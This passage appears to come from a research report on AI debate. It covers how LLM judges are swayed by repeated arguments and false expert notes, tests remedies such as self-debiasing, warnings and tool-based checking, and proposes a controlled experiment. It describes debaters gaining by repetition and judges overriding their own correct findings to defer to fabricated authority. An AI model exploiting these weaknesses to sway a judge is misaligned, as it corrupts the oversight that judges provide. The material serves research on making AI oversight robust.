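A filter can easily delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. If it misses some repeats, a debater can still gain by repeating arguments. In the toy debate, the filter would have to catch three quarters of repeats before a repeat became worth no more than the false side's weakest argument. The automatic similarity scores in Lai's debates tracked human labels of repetition too weakly to achieve that. A filter could also delete a rebuttal that has to restate the argument it answers, or testimony from a second witness who happens to use the same words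 as the first.

A separate model could also list the distinct claims, with the evidence and the opponent's answer beside each one. The judge then sees every claim once, however often the debater made it. The list should record who observed what, so that the judge can still count independent witnesses separately.

Having a model list the claims moves the problem to that model. It may split one claim into three entries, and Liu, Zhou and Wang found that small models give more weight to the same text when it is presented as several records. Repetition could also influence which claims the model includes. In the detective debates, people who cited physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This hints that organising a case around evidence may help, but the cases in which physical evidence came up may have been easier.

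Other remedies change the judge or the scoring. Fine-tuning made one small model much less responsive to duplicate tables, though it may also have taught the model to ignore real confirmation. Length-controlled scoring doesn't detect repetition when the speeches are equally long, and word limits cap the number of repeats without removing the incentive to repeat.

### Warnings and second thoughts

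A judge can also try to correct itself. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared two ways of doing this. One is to warn the judge about a named bias before it reads the answers. The other, *self-debiasing*, has the judge give a verdict, examine it for that bias and then decide again. Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of three models and seven biases. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for two of the biases:

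| Judge and bias | No remedy | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, verbosity | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, verbosity | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B, verbosity | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, authority | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B, authority | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Self-debiasing worked better against verbosity bias, while warnings worked better against authority bias, here a preference for answers with fabricated citations. When Claude reviewed its verdicts on those answers, it often recognised that the citation was fake but still called its verdict unbiased. Repetition wasn't one of the seven biases, and it isn't clear which method would work better against it.

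Naming a specific bias can help a judge more than asking it to look for bias in general. On verbosity, Claude's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8% when it looked for "any systematic bias", and to 98.6% when it looked for verbosity. A judge that hasn't been told about repetition might therefore overlook it.

Overcorrection can also raise these accuracy figures. In the authority test, the fake citation always supported the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would score very well. A judge warned about repetition might likewise turn against any repeated claim, as GPT-6 Sol did without a warning in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

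### Judges that can check

Letting the judge check facts seems the most promising remedy, because a judge that has confirmed a claim doesn't need to rely on how often it heard it. But a judge with access to the facts may still not follow them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools for inspecting another system's work, such as running its code or querying its database. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the model and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

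In a single example, the judge confirmed that 200 customer records had reached a database and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. After reading a note that an expert had found the work a failure, the judge confirmed the same 200 records but wrote that it would defer to the expert, and failed the work with a confidence of 0.70. The verdicts are opposite, so the change is much larger than the 29-point difference between the two confidences.

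In 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. More investigation didn't protect these models, since their verdicts flipped more often in cases they had investigated longer.

The note appeared only once, so this is evidence about deference to authority, not repetition. A debater also has less authority than an independent expert. Notes placed partway through the record of the work had only about half the effect of notes in the judge's instructions, and a debater's speech is more like a note in the record. I still want to know whether a judge with tools follows its own findings when a debater keeps denying them.

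A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts. It also cut helpful ones, in which a true note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts. If *p* is the share of verdicts that the judge gets right without a note, the warning improves overall accuracy when

0.13 × p > 0.18 × (1 − p)

which requires *p* to be above about 58%. The warning is therefore worthwhile for a fairly good judge and harmful for a poor one, at least when the notes always contradict the judge's first verdict, as they did here.

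### A direct test at equal length

A direct test would keep everything in a debate fixed except what fills a few passages of one debater's speeches. In the ship debate from the beginning of this report, the target might be the claim that only the engineer had a key. The debater would make the claim once in every version, and three further passages of equal length would contain one of the following:

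| Version | The three further passages | What a sound judge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Neutral text that neither supports nor weakens the claim | Give the baseline verdict |
| Exact repeats | The same claim, word for word | Stay at the baseline |
| Paraphrases | The same claim in new words | Stay at the baseline |
| New evidence | Three more facts from the story that support the claim | Move towards the claim |

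The main results would be differences in the judge's log-odds for the debater's answer:

repetition effect = exact repeats − filler

effect of rewording = paraphrases − exact repeats

response to evidence = new evidence − filler

Half of the target claims should be true and half false, and each should appear equally often in every version, so that repetition carries no information about truth. As with consultancy, results for true and false claims should be reported separately. New evidence for a false claim would be real facts that happen to support it, and a sound judge should give weight to those too.

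The newest judges mark down padding, so they might penalise the filler version and make repetition look persuasive by comparison. A fifth version that states the claim once, without filler, would show whether this happens. Brown and colleagues used a similar control, a neutral note of the same length as their false one. The repeated sentence shouldn't contain the letter or word that the judge has to output, because copying alone could then produce the whole effect.

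For the detective debates, Liu and colleagues planned the facts and arguments in each turn separately from the style, which let them change the wording while mostly keeping the content. A direct test could write its speeches the same way, but it should keep all the resulting debates instead of selecting those that sway language models. The opponent's speeches would stay fixed at first. A second round could let the opponent object, to measure how much of the effect an objection removes.

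The test would need many different stories. If the difference between two versions varies from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the test needs about 800 debates to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1. That shift would move a judge from 50% to only 52.5%, but training could still reward it.

Researchers could then use the same debates to compare the remedies. A good remedy would bring the results for exact repeats and paraphrases down to the filler baseline without changing the judge's response to new evidence. Without the new-evidence version, a remedy that made the judge ignore the debaters would appear to work.
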